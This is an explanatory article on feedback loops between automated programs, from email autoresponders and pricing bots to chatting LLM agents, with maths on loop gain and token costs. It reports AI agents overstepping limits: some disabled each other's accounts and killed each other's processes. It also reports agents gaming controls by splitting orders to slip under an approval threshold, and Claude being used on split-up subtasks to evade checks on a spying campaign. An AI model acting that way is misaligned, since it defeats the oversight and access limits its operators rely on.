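# Feedback loops between automated agents, from mail responders to chatting LLM agents

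## What a feedback loop between automated agents is

A feedback loop between automated agents is an exchange in which two programs can keep reacting to each other's output without human action. Such loops occur in email, among Wikipedia's maintenance programs and, more recently, between programs that run on large language models. Some fill a mailbox with useless messages. Others have gone on for years without anyone stepping in, or have ended with one program locking another out of a computer.

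### Two out-of-office replies

The smallest case is two programs that send out-of-office notes. Moore (2004) describes it in one sentence of *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, an Internet standards document better known as RFC 3834.

Suppose Ana emails Ben, then turns on her out-of-office reply and leaves for two weeks. Ben is already away, with his own out-of-office reply on. Both programs answer every message they receive with a note saying that the owner is away.

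1. Ana's question reaches Ben's mailbox. The arrival is the trigger, and Ben's program acts on it by sending Ana a note that Ben is away.
2. Ben's note reaches Ana's mailbox. The instruction there makes no distinction between a note and a question, so the arrival is again a trigger, and Ana's program sends Ben a note that Ana is away.
3. Ana's note reaches Ben's mailbox, and Ben's program does what it did in step 1.

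From here on, steps 2 and 3 alternate. Moore calls a message that causes an automatic reply the "subject message" and the reply itself the "response". In the loop, each response becomes the next subject message. A person wrote only the first message, and deleting it after step 1 would not affect the loop.

If each note takes five seconds to arrive and trigger a reply, the pair produces 12 messages a minute and 17,280 a day, half of them in each mailbox. Nothing in either instruction ends the exchange, so it continues until Ana or Ben comes back, a mailbox fills up, or an administrator notices the load. Ordinary vacation programs have checks that this pair lacks, and Moore's standard rules out programs that blindly answer every message they receive.

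### The terms

An automated agent is any program that observes events and acts on them without a person approving each action. Ana's program is one, and so is a program that corrects spelling in an encyclopedia every night. A responder is an automated agent whose action is to send a reply to a message it receives. A bot is an automated agent that works through an account of its own on a platform that people use too, for example Wikipedia or the chat service Discord, so that its edits and messages appear in the same places as those of human users. (Some authors use "bot" much more widely. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, apply it to any program that is persistent, autonomous and reactive, which takes in web crawlers and trading algorithms.)

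An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, that a program called a harness runs repeatedly. The model only produces text. The harness gives it tools, memory and incoming messages, turns its text into actions such as running a command or sending an email, feeds the results back as input, and decides when the model runs again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without it as an agent. So every LLM agent already contains a loop before it interacts with another agent.

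Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. The context window is the number of tokens a model can read in one call. To follow a conversation, a model normally has to receive the earlier messages again with each call. If two LLM agents exchange messages of 100 tokens and every call includes the whole history, the model reads about 20,000 tokens in the 200th call and about two million over all 200 calls, although the conversation itself is only 20,000 tokens long. Each step of an out-of-office loop takes the same amount of work, whereas each call in this loop costs more than the last, until the history no longer fits into the context window and the harness has to shorten it.

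A termination condition is a test that ends an exchange, such as whether a message contains a keyword, a task is finished, or a certain number of turns has passed. Some of these tests depend on what the agents write. If two agents are set to stop when one of them writes "done", they may never stop, because neither may write it. A bound is a limit on turns, time, retries or spending that holds whatever the agents output. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a study of LLM agent programs, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their definition of a faulty loop on this distinction. They argue that repetition is normal in such programs and becomes a failure when it can keep triggering costly actions, or keep adding to the stored history, with no effective bound over the whole repeated path. A limit elsewhere in the code does not prevent this failure. Ana's and Ben's responders have neither a termination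 condition nor a bound.

Agents can form a loop without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, so a file that both agents read and write counts. Two programs that have no record of each other can form a loop through such a file, each reversing the other's changes.

### Four patterns

The two responders are in the simplest kind of loop, in which each message triggers one reply and the exchange continues at a steady pace. LLM agents can do this too. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, Discord and a file system, two agents relayed messages to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

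In another pattern, one message triggers many. Suppose a mailing list has ten subscribers whose responders reply to the list address instead of to the individual sender. When a person posts one message, the responders send ten notes. Each note reaches the nine other responders, which makes 90 notes in the next round, then 810, then 7,290. The loop gain is the average number of new automatic actions that one automatic action triggers. It is one for Ana and Ben and nine on this list.

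Programmers call the multiplying kind "sorcerer's apprentice mode". Moore defines it as a bug in a protocol, the rules by which programs exchange messages. Under some circumstances, receiving one message causes a program to send several, and each of those triggers the same bug when it arrives. Moore took the definition from the term's entry in the Jargon File, an old glossary of programmers' slang, which traces the name to Goethe's poem by way of the Disney film *Fantasia*. In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it, and splits it with an axe, after which both halves fetch water.

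The definition is narrower than the way people sometimes use the phrase. It requires multiple messages for each one received, so Ana and Ben's exchange, with its single reply each time, does not strictly qualify. Moore's wording also separates mail loops from sorcerer's apprentice mode, listing one "or" the other among the troubles that automatic mail programs cause. In practice, a pair of responders can run for two weeks and fill two mailboxes, while the mailing list above passes half a million notes in its sixth round.

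In another pattern, agents keep undoing each other's corrections, usually by changing a shared object instead of writing to each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues found Wikipedia bots that kept reverting each other's edits, in some cases for years. A revert restores an earlier version of a page and so undoes someone else's edit. Only the page history grows in such a loop. A reader who opens the article sees the version left by the last bot to edit it and may never suspect that the bots are undoing each other's edits.

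The remaining pattern is escalation, in which each side takes stronger measures than before. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three LLM agents with orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages disabled each other's user accounts and ran scripts that kept killing the others' processes. The number of actions may stay small, which makes escalation hard to spot with a simple message counter. Stopping the agents also does not restore the earlier state, because someone still has to unlock the accounts and remove the scripts.

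One incident can move between patterns. In the Anthropic experiment, one agent's written reasoning shows that it compared cutting off the others' access with an "infinite deploy war", in which each agent would keep replacing the others' version of the program with its own. Such a war would be endless mutual correction, and its tedium can give an agent a reason to escalate by cutting off access.

### Why people seldom get stuck

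If Ben had been answering his own mail, he would have read that Ana was away and not replied. Even when two people keep thanking each other out of courtesy, they stop within a few rounds, because they get tired, notice that the messages are repeating, and can leave one unanswered without a rule that permits it. The bare responder sends its thousandth note as easily as its first, keeps no record of earlier messages to compare with a new one, and is instructed to reply in every case.

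Wikipedia allows a rough comparison of people and bots, because both revert edits there under the same conditions. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots tend to revert each other in turn, while among people it is more common for one editor to revert another repeatedly with few reverts in return. They grouped pairs with more than five reverts between them by how the conflict unfolded. On the English edition, 43% of the human pairs had quick, one-sided conflicts, compared with 20% of the bot pairs. This fits the idea that people drop out but does not establish it, because the data cover only who reverted whom and when. An editor who stopped may have lost interest, conceded the point or never seen the revert. Many people also persisted. About 23% of the human pairs reverted each other almost evenly, compared with 12% of the bot pairs.

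People occasionally get caught in these loops too, and the standard example again involves mail. Someone sends a message to a large distribution list by mistake, and a few recipients reply to the whole list. Others then write to the whole list to demand that everyone stop, and the traffic can become heavy enough to take down the mail server. Each of these people could see the repetition, but didn't realize that a message meant to end the exchange would trigger more replies.

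LLM agents fall somewhere between the responder and the person. They do not tire, and according to Anthropic's account of its experiments, they keep working until they complete their objective or meet an obstacle. But they read what arrives, so they could notice repetition. The evidence on whether they act on it is mixed. In the experiments of *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing text like the text they received. Replies were limited to 50 tokens, often too few for a complete sentence, and longer replies might have led to different results. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) includes a debate about school uniforms in which Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini ended up thanking each other, and a conversation about New Year's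 resolutions in which Claude Haiku wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern". Whether such a remark ends the conversation depends partly on the harness. If the harness passes on every message and calls the other model for an answer, it will do so even when the message proposes stopping.

### When each part does what it should

Ana's and Ben's programs were badly made by Moore's standard, which forbids the instruction they follow. But they did exactly what their owners asked, answering every message promptly and truthfully. A test of either program on its own, with a person at the other end, would have found no fault.

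Other cases are harder to judge. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two LLM agents. One is meant to keep products in stock, and the other to limit the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent raises its orders to hold three months of supply, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and excess stock, while both agents meet their targets. Both targets are reasonable, and a retailer might well give them to human managers.

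Reid and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection of agents. The warning is sound enough, but it does not explain how Ana's and Ben's programs can go wrong together when each one, inspected alone, meets its specification.

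## When a loop dies out, keeps going or grows

Whether a loop dies out, keeps going or grows depends partly on the loop gain, R, which is the average number of automatic replies that each automatic reply sets off. If a person's message sets off one automatic reply, the next three rounds bring an average of R, R² and R³ replies. These averages shrink if R is below 1, stay the same if it is 1, and grow if it is above 1.

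When R is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) automatic messages, counting the first. Two agents that each answer half of the messages they receive produce two messages on average, and two that answer nine in ten produce ten. If they answer 999 in a thousand, the average is 1,000, so an exchange that is certain to end can still run for a long time.

If every action triggers exactly one more, R is 1 and the exchange continues at a rate that depends only on the delay. With a delay of an hour instead of five seconds, Ana's and Ben's responders would send 24 notes a day, and perhaps nobody would complain.

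When R is above 1, the traffic grows geometrically. With R = 2 and a delay of five seconds, there are twelve rounds in a minute, which multiply the traffic by 4,096. A longer delay would slow the growth but not stop it.

These are averages, and a single exchange can differ from them. Suppose each message has an even chance of triggering three replies or none. R is then 1.5, yet an exchange that starts with one message has about a 62% chance of dying out. This probability, q, satisfies q = ½ + ½q³, because either the first message triggers no replies or all three branches die out. A developer who tested such a system only once would probably see nothing wrong.

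Mathematicians call this model a branching process, and recent work on groups of agents uses it. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), a study of LLM agents working together on tasks, counts the new claims that one claim generates when agents delegate, revise, contradict or combine. Cascades of claims stay small when that number is below 1, grow rapidly when it is above 1, and vary widely in size when it is near 1. Even growing cascades eventually stop, because the number of agents, their context and the depth of the task are finite.

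When agents differ, whether a loop dies out or grows depends on the gain over a full circuit. If one program sends three messages for each one it receives and its partner answers one in four, each circuit multiplies the traffic by 0.75 and the loop dies out. If the partner answers every second message, the factor is 1.5 and the loop grows. For larger groups, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise influences (its spectral radius) replaces R. *Contagion Networks* (2026) uses this measure to study how preferences spread among LLM agents. It sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so the spectral radius can never fall below 1, and only the excess over 1 indicates growth. It acknowledges that subtracting the self-influence would be more conventional.

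Measuring R is harder when agents also act unprompted. An LLM agent that visits a forum every few hours might have posted anyway, and counting that post as a reaction would inflate R. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) avoids this problem with simulated agents by running each simulation with and without a disturbance, using the same random numbers, and counting only the changes the disturbance caused. This method doesn't work on a live platform, which can't be rerun under the same conditions.

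Evidence from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents may post, nevertheless points to a low gain. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, reconstructed its threads from 223,317 comments made in roughly the first week. Most comments never got a direct reply, and the replies that came typically arrived within seconds. Agents reacted to opening posts much more than to each other's reactions, as branching theory predicts when R is below 1. Eziz approximates the chance that a thread reaches depth K as q^(K−1), where q is the share of comments that get a reply within a given time. If q were 0.1, one thread in 10,000 would reach depth five, however fast the replies came. But Eziz notes that the platform's ranking, its moderation or the scheduling of the agents could produce the same pattern. The same agents might have a higher gain on a site that showed them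 every reply.

### Three responders on a mailing list

A mailing list might have three responders that each reply to every message from anyone else and send the reply to the whole list. When a person posts one message, three replies go out. Each reply triggers one from each of the other two responders, so R is 2 and the next three rounds bring 6, 12 and 24 replies. Round ten brings 1,536, for a total of 3,069. At five seconds per round, this takes 50 seconds. After another 50 seconds, a single round would bring more than 1.5 million replies.

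Suppose each responder now remembers whom it has answered and answers any given sender only once, as many real mail responders do. Three notes go out in the first round and six in the second. By then each responder has answered the person and both of the other responders, so the exchange stops at nine notes. With this rule, n responders send at most n² notes after one person's message. If another person posts the next day, only three more notes follow, because the responders have already answered each other.

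The mixed cases are more interesting. Suppose only some of the three responders have the memory:

| Responders with a memory | Notes in successive rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 … | Grows without limit |
| One | 3, 6, 8, 8, 8 … | Continues at eight per round |
| Two | 3, 6, 4, 0 | Stops after 13 notes |
| Three | 3, 6, 0 | Stops after nine notes |

If one of the three responders has a memory, the other two keep answering each other, one note for each note received, so R settles at 1. If two have memories, the third answers the notes it has received and then gets no more. Giving one responder a memory is therefore enough to prevent the explosion, and giving two a memory ends the exchange.

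### Two booksellers and a price of $23.7 million

The number of actions can stay constant while something else grows. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each changed a price about once a day, and the price rose to more than $23 million. R, counted in actions, was 1, so a monitor that counted price changes would have shown nothing unusual.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, gives the details. A member of Michael Eisen's biology lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 work by Peter Lawrence that was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54. There were also two new copies, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page and worked out the rule behind the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new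 price. One full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

a rise of about 27% a day, which doubles a price in just under three days.

The number of cycles can be calculated from the prices. On the first day bordeebook's price was 1.270589 × $1,730,045.91, or about $2.198 million. The peak of $23,698,655.93 is 10.78 times as much, and reaching it takes ln(10.78)/ln(1.2684) = 10.0 cycles. CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) says Eisen watched the prices from April 8 to April 18, which matches ten daily cycles. The news agency UPI (2011) gives the same multipliers, but its report also relies on Eisen, so it isn't independent confirmation. The close fit between the multipliers, the dates and the peak is better evidence that he had the rule right.

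The sellers' reasons for choosing these multipliers are less certain. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a percent makes obvious sense for profnath. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, which would require a markup. Neither seller answered CNN's questions.

On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. It is unclear who stepped in. Kent Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, writes that profnath noticed, while UPI reports Eisen's view that an Amazon employee probably did. Whoever it was corrected the price but apparently left the rule in place. At 27% a day, the prices would have taken about 51 days to return to their peak, but they rose faster than that. Anderson found the book at $237.19 on April 23, and CNN found a new copy at $976.98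 on April 25. A fourfold rise in two days is too fast for one cycle a day, so the programs may have started to run more often, or someone may have changed a setting.

Both programs are harmless when the rival's price is fixed. If the rival copy stays at $100, bordeebook's program sets its price at $127.06 and profnath's sets its at $99.83, and neither price changes again. As Eisen points out, the spiral requires only that the product of the two factors exceed 1. If both sellers had multiplied the other's price by 0.9983, the prices would have fallen by about a third of a percent a day and halved in under seven months.

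### What a long conversation costs

Two chatting LLM agents can also have a loop gain of 1 and a growing quantity, in this case the text that the models have to read. Suppose every message is m tokens long and every call includes all earlier messages. The model that writes message k first reads k − 1 messages, or m(k − 1) tokens. Summed over N messages, this gives

m × N(N − 1)/2 ≈ mN²/2 input tokens.

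When agents exchange 1,000 messages of 500 tokens each, the models read about 250 million tokens to produce a 500,000-token conversation. A loop that runs twice as long costs four times as much, so most of the cost of an unnoticed loop comes from its later messages.

The formula changes if the harness drops the oldest messages to keep each call within a context window of W tokens. The number of tokens per call then rises until the window is full and stays level afterwards. With W = 100,000, the window fills after 200 messages, which use about 10 million tokens in total. The other 800 calls use 100,000 tokens each, bringing the total to about 90 million. A larger window can therefore make the same loop more expensive. If the harness doesn't shorten the history, the call fails once the window is full, which may end the loop by accident.

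Many providers also charge less for cached input, meaning text at the start of a call that the system has recently processed and stored. The discount makes rereading cheaper, but the cost still grows with the square of N. It also interacts badly with shortening, because a cache normally works only as long as the beginning of the text is unchanged, and dropping the oldest message changes the beginning. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. The 1,000 messages then cost as much as the following numbers of full-price input tokens:

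| | No discount | Cached text at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history kept | 250 million | about 26 million |
| Oldest message dropped each time to stay under 100,000 tokens | 90 million | about 81 million |

With caching, a harness that trims its history at every step can cost three times as much as one that trims nothing. Trimming rarely and in large blocks avoids most of the extra cost. A slow loop may lose the caching discount anyway, since providers keep cached text only for a limited time.

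### Whether any part is at fault

A responder terminates in the ordinary sense, since it receives a message, sends an answer and is idle until the next message comes. Whether the exchange terminates depends on the combination of agents, not on any one of them. In the first three rows of the table of three responders, the same program without a memory takes part in an exchange that grows, one that continues and one that stops. An engineer who examined only this program could not predict which of these would happen. Bordeebook's markup of 27% would not be enough to predict the outcome either.

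The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of accidents along these lines after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unfamiliar or unplanned ways. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow, quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*). According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, such an accident involves several trivial failures, each with a backup, and the structure that lets them interact causes the disaster.

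Mail responders fit this theory only in part. They are tightly coupled, because the arrival of one note immediately triggers the next. But nothing in them fails, even trivially, and two programs with one instruction each are hardly complex. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes a system as complex in Perrow's sense when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. The two programs are complex in this sense only because Ana doesn't know what Ben's program will do with her note.

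Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who works on software safety, argues that accidents can also happen without any failure, through interactions among components that all meet their specifications. She argues that software makes this more likely because it lets engineers connect more parts than they can think through. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on MIT's system safety website, likewise starts from Perrow's two properties and proposes a systems approach meant to avoid the limits of his theory. This approach seems to fit feedback loops better than Perrow's. Ana's and Ben's responders lack a shared constraint that automatic notes should not trigger automatic notes.

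*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI agents. It warns that errors acceptable in one agent can compound in a network, and that developers test today's systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Its main historical example of a feedback loop is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume reached almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. The crash is not a pure example, because later studies, as the paper acknowledges, concluded that trading algorithms did not cause it but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. It better illustrates the paper's point about speed, since traders had only minutes to watch it unfold, while Eisen had ten days to watch a price double every three days.

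Reid and colleagues' warning about collections of safe agents applies to more than termination. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Will Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Checking each subtask on its own missed the harm, just as checking each responder on its own misses the loop, although this case involved no feedback loop.

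One objection is that a program without a bound is simply a bad program. Victor Rosenman, the head of a company that sells pricing software, took this view of the fly book. He told CNN that sellers can easily prevent such price spirals by setting a floor and a ceiling, and called failing to do so "a very basic mistake". Hou and colleagues similarly trace endless loops in agent programs to code that repeats without an effective bound.

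The objection is right about the cases so far. A price ceiling in one program would have been enough to stop the rise. If profnath's price had never gone above $200, bordeebook's would have settled at $254.12, and both would have stayed there. Profnath could have set that ceiling without knowing anything about its rival. Testing a single responder can also reveal the problem within a minute, provided the test runs it against a second copy of the same program rather than a person.

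*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay that applies Perrow's theory to aviation, notes that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. By that definition, an accident that arises from their interaction is a component fault, though possibly in a component that nobody owns.

So whether the responders are faulty depends on what their specification covers. Both are correct by their owners' instructions and defective by Moore's standard, even if their code stays the same. In that sense, the puzzle of a failure without a faulty part depends partly on how someone defined the part's job.

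A bound can guarantee that an exchange ends and still be too loose. If 1,000 responders on one mailing list each remember whom they have answered and send only one note per sender, each sends at most 1,000 notes after a first message, but together they send a million. Two chat agents with a limit of 1,000 messages can still read 250 million tokens. A ceiling of $1,000 would still have let the price of the fly book reach about 28 times that of a used copy. An engineer can check, one program at a time, that every exchange will end, but whether it ends soon enough depends on how many agents take part and how much each action consumes, which the author of a single program often cannot know. For the retailer's stock and cash agents, it is not even obvious what to limit, since a shop cannot stop ordering after a fixed number of purchases.

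## Mail responders and network services that answer each other

For decades, email engineers have dealt with programs that answer each other, usually without controlling both ends. In *Tools in the war on mail loops*, Bernstein (1997) described how his mail server software, qmail, avoids loops. He also warned that the war "can never be won", because servers elsewhere can defeat any method of prevention.

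### How mail loops form

Every email has a header and an envelope. The header contains the From, To and Subject lines, along with others that mail programs usually hide. When one mail server passes a message to the next, it also sends the envelope, which contains the delivery address and a return address for failure reports. The return address can differ from the From address. On delivery, the last server copies the return address into a header line named Return-Path.

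A loop can form without any replies. If Ana forwards her work mail to her home account and her home mail to her work account, every message goes back and forth between the two servers. Bernstein gives a worse example, in which a user with three accounts forwards each one to the other two so that all mail will arrive in all three. The number of copies doubles at every step. If the servers give up on a message after 50 steps, the sender receives 2⁵⁰ failure notices, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

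Failure notices, called bounces, can also form loops. Suppose a message has an invalid destination address and an invalid return address. The destination's server sends a bounce to the return address. The server there can't deliver it, so it sends a bounce back. If neither server accepts mail at the address from which it sends bounces, they keep sending each other bounces.

A single vacation responder is enough to start a loop on a mailing list. It replies to a post, the list sends the reply to all subscribers, including the responder's owner, and the responder then replies to its own message. Each reply triggers only one more, so the loop gain is one, but every subscriber receives every reply.

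Ticket systems, which companies use to track support requests, can get into a loop by acknowledging each other's acknowledgements:

1. An employee of company A writes to company B's support desk from A's own support address.
2. B's system opens ticket 5001 and sends an acknowledgement to A's support address.
3. A's system finds no ticket of its own that matches, so it opens ticket 301 and acknowledges that.
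4. B's system doesn't recognize the message as part of ticket 5001. It opens ticket 5002 and sends another acknowledgement.

Each round adds a new ticket to each company's queue, and someone has to close them all. The loop ends at step 4 if A's acknowledgement keeps B's ticket number in its subject line and B's system acknowledges only new tickets.

### Which defense cuts which loop

The oldest and simplest way to prevent bounces about bounces is to send each bounce with an empty return address, written <>. If the bounce fails, the next server has nowhere to report the failure. An empty return address can also stop loops between vacation notes. If Ben's note has one and Ana's program replies to the return address, the loop ends there. But the note still has Ben's address in its From line, and a program that replies to that address will continue the loop. Moore therefore recommends sending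 automatic replies to the Return-Path address, not the one in the From or Reply-To line.

In qmail, Bernstein extended the idea into a fixed order. An ordinary message can lead to a bounce, and a failed bounce can lead to a "double bounce" to the local administrator, but qmail sends nothing if the double bounce fails. No automatic step goes back up this order, and within each stage the number of steps a message has taken can only rise until it reaches a limit, so every chain of automatic messages must end. These rules limit the length of each chain but not the number of chains, so the user with three accounts could cause a quadrillion bounces under a limit of 50.

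Servers count those steps with trace lines. Each server that passes a message on adds a line beginning with "Received" to the header, and a server that finds too many of these lines treats the message as looping and refuses it. According to O'Reilly's *Sendmail, 3rd Edition*, a handbook for the mail server sendmail, the default limit is 25, although an Internet standard suggests 100. SparkPost's *mail loop*, a manual page for another mail server, gives a default of 20. That is rather tight, since Bernstein knew of legitimate messages that took as many as 20 steps.

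The count also can't show whether a message is still in a loop. In *More intelligent mail loop detection*, Youngman (2007) described messages that had looped inside someone else's server, escaped and reached his own, which bounced them for having too many Received lines. He asked whether a server could instead check if it had seen the message before. Bernstein's software does something similar. Each forwarding account or mailing list adds its own address to the message in a line called Delivered-To, and the program refuses the message if that address is already there.

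With the three forwarding accounts, this check reduces the quadrillion bounces to six if all three hosts use it. If only one does, the other two keep passing copies to each other and to the host with the check, and the sender gets a few hundred bounces. A mailing list where only one of three responders records its senders behaves in much the same way.

Trace lines usually don't stop reply loops. Each reply is a new message with a new header, so the count of trace lines starts again, and two vacation programs can answer each other indefinitely without any message reaching a limit of 25. Some of qmail's reply programs avoid this by copying the trace lines of the message they answer, but this works only if the program at the other end copies them too.

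The Auto-Submitted header line is meant to prevent reply loops. A program that answers a message marks its reply "auto-replied", and one that sends messages on a schedule marks them "auto-generated". Other responders should not answer either kind of message. For the exchange to end after one note, Ben's program must mark its note and Ana's must check for the mark. Moore also suggests starting the subject line with "Auto:" for human readers, but recommends that software not rely on it.

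Mailing lists often add header lines that begin with "List-" or read "Precedence: list". A vacation program can use these to recognize list traffic and send no reply. It can also check whether its owner's address is among the recipients, since a post to a list is normally addressed only to the list.

The remaining defense is to answer each sender only once in a given period. This does not depend on the other program respecting any headers.

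Moore's standard requires some of these defenses and recommends or permits others. In Internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a rule that a developer may break for a good reason after considering the consequences, and MAY marks an option. Some rules also depend on the type of responder. A personal responder acts for one recipient, a group responder acts for many, and a service responder gives access to a service such as file retrieval.

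| Defense | Loop it cuts | Force in Moore's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Don't reply to an empty return address | Replies to bounces | MUST |
| Send replies with an empty return address | Bounces of replies, and replies to replies | MAY, but the return address SHOULD make loops unlikely |
| Mark replies with Auto-Submitted, and don't answer marked messages | Replies to replies | SHOULD, for both parts |
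| Send each reply to only one recipient | Loops that multiply | SHOULD |
| Refuse messages with list headers | Replies to mailing lists | MAY |
| Send absence notes only if the message names the owner as a recipient | Replies to mailing lists | SHOULD, for personal and group responders |
| Don't repeat an absence note to the same sender for several days | Any loop in which the sender's address stays the same | SHOULD, for personal and group responders, with seven days as the recommended default |
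| Prevent loops when asking for replies to go to a responder | Ticket systems answering each other | MUST, with no method given |

The table omits limits on Received lines because they belong to the rules for mail servers, not responders. Moore also makes the rule against blindly answering every message a MUST, but most of the specific protections are only SHOULDs. The MUST that covers ticket systems doesn't specify what a developer should build. The limit of one note per sender doesn't apply to ticket systems, since a customer who reports two problems expects two acknowledgements.

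### Storms by people and by software

Accounts of "mail storms" often mix messages that people wrote with messages that programs sent. People wrote most of the messages in the best-known storm, at Microsoft. Bliss (2013), in *I survived Bedlam3*, dates its start to the morning of October 14, 1997, when Microsoft had just introduced a new version of its mail server, Exchange, inside the company. An employee discovered being on an unfamiliar distribution list called Bedlam DL3 and wrote to the whole list asking to leave it. Others replied to everyone with "Me too!" or with requests to stop replying to everyone.

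*Me Too!* (2004), a Microsoft blog post by Larry Osterman, gives a rough estimate of the traffic. It assumes that 1,000 of the 13,000 people on the list replied, which makes 13 million copies, and that 200 of those 1,000 had set their mail programs to request a receipt from each recipient, which adds 2.6 million automatic messages. The total is 15.6 million messages in about an hour, about a sixth of them written by software. The post also gives the size of the list as 25,000 at one point, which would raise the total to 30 million under the same assumptions.

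The receipts made the storm bigger but couldn't have kept it going, because a receipt doesn't trigger another message. A bug did cause a loop in the program that moved mail between servers. The program crashed on any message with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after delivering 8,000 copies. When it restarted, the message was still in its queue, so it sent the message to the same 8,000 people and crashed again. Shutting the program down only postponed the problem, because the messages would still be waiting when it restarted. Recovery took about two days, and Microsoft then limited the number of recipients per message in Exchange.

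In January 2019, Microsoft had another email storm, which CBS News' *More than 11,000 at Microsoft said to be ensnared in "reply all" email loop* (2019) compares to the first. This time a program apparently sent the opening message, a notification from the code-hosting service GitHub, and people sent the replies.

By contrast, software wrote every message in a storm in August 2022 at RIPE, a European organization for network operators. *Autoresponders* (González Berdasco, 2022) reports that a RIPE mailing list received 477 copies of a single out-of-office note. The responder, which started only on the day its owner was due back at work, answered every message without a waiting period, including its own note each time the list sent it back. The responder and the list belonged to the same organization, so González Berdasco suspects very little delay between rounds. The count is per subscriber,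 so a list with 1,000 subscribers would mean 477,000 deliveries.

A similar loop hit the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) on November 10, 2025. Shortly after noon UTC, a subscriber's vacation responder began answering posts from two days earlier, including a monthly report that a research project generates automatically. Within 20 minutes the responder was quoting and answering its own note. Hamel (2025), who helps run the list, was asleep when the loop started. About three hours later he announced that he had cut off the subscriber's address and deleted the queued notes, but couldn't recall those already sent. According to another message in the thread, the subscriber was boarding a flight and would fix the responder after landing.

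### Why the defenses fail

NANOG's subscribers are network operators, who could be expected to know about vacation loops, and some of them blamed the responder's owner. Giorgio Bonfiglio, whom Hammett (2025) quotes, objected that many mail programs don't let users choose which messages get an automatic reply. People who turn on such a responder can't know whether it follows Moore's rules and often can't change how it behaves.

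Even experts disagree about what common software does. In a discussion quoted by Hanna (2025), one operator said that Microsoft Exchange answers every message and ignores list headers. Hamel replied with a link to Microsoft's documentation, according to which Exchange sends only one reply to each sender. Both could have seen what they described, since the behavior also depends on settings.

The RIPE list set "Precedence: list", but the responder ignored it. Moore's standard allows this, leaving the choice to the developer because programs use this nonstandard line in many different ways. But the responder broke the standard's rule on repeated notes, and probably the one on naming the owner as a recipient. Following either rule would have stopped the loop.

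In NANOG's archive, the From line of each post gives the list's own address next to the author's name. A responder that replies to the From address therefore writes to every subscriber, whereas one that replies to the return address normally doesn't reach the list. Using one address for every post can also reduce the number of replies, because a responder that remembers whom it has answered treats all the posts as coming from one sender and replies only once.

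Ticket systems can have the opposite effect. Many use a separate address for each ticket, such as ticket-5001@example.com and ticket-5002@example.com, so that replies reach the right ticket. A vacation responder that answers each address only once every seven days treats each of these as a new correspondent. If the ticket system opens a new ticket for every vacation note and acknowledges it from a new address, the two can keep answering each other indefinitely.

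A support system can also end up on a mailing list by accident. Wittkop, NANOG's program director, dealt with a subscriber whose mailbox apparently fed into their company's support system, which sent automatic replies to people who posted. The list already held posts from that address for approval, but this didn't stop replies to individuals. She decided the case fell under the rule on vacation messages and stopped list mail to the address.

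Header lines can also disappear or change in transit. Administrators sometimes turn off trace lines, which makes loop detection less accurate, according to SparkPost's manual. Bernstein found that some servers rewrite the empty return address as "<@host>", which looks like a real address to the next program, so qmail discards mail to addresses of that form. Axway's *KB Article #102272*, a support note, attributes a forwarding loop to a server that replied without the empty return address. A gateway that turns email into chat or text messages may drop the header altogether, and Moore's standard excludes these other kinds of messaging.

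### Echo, chargen and errors that answer errors

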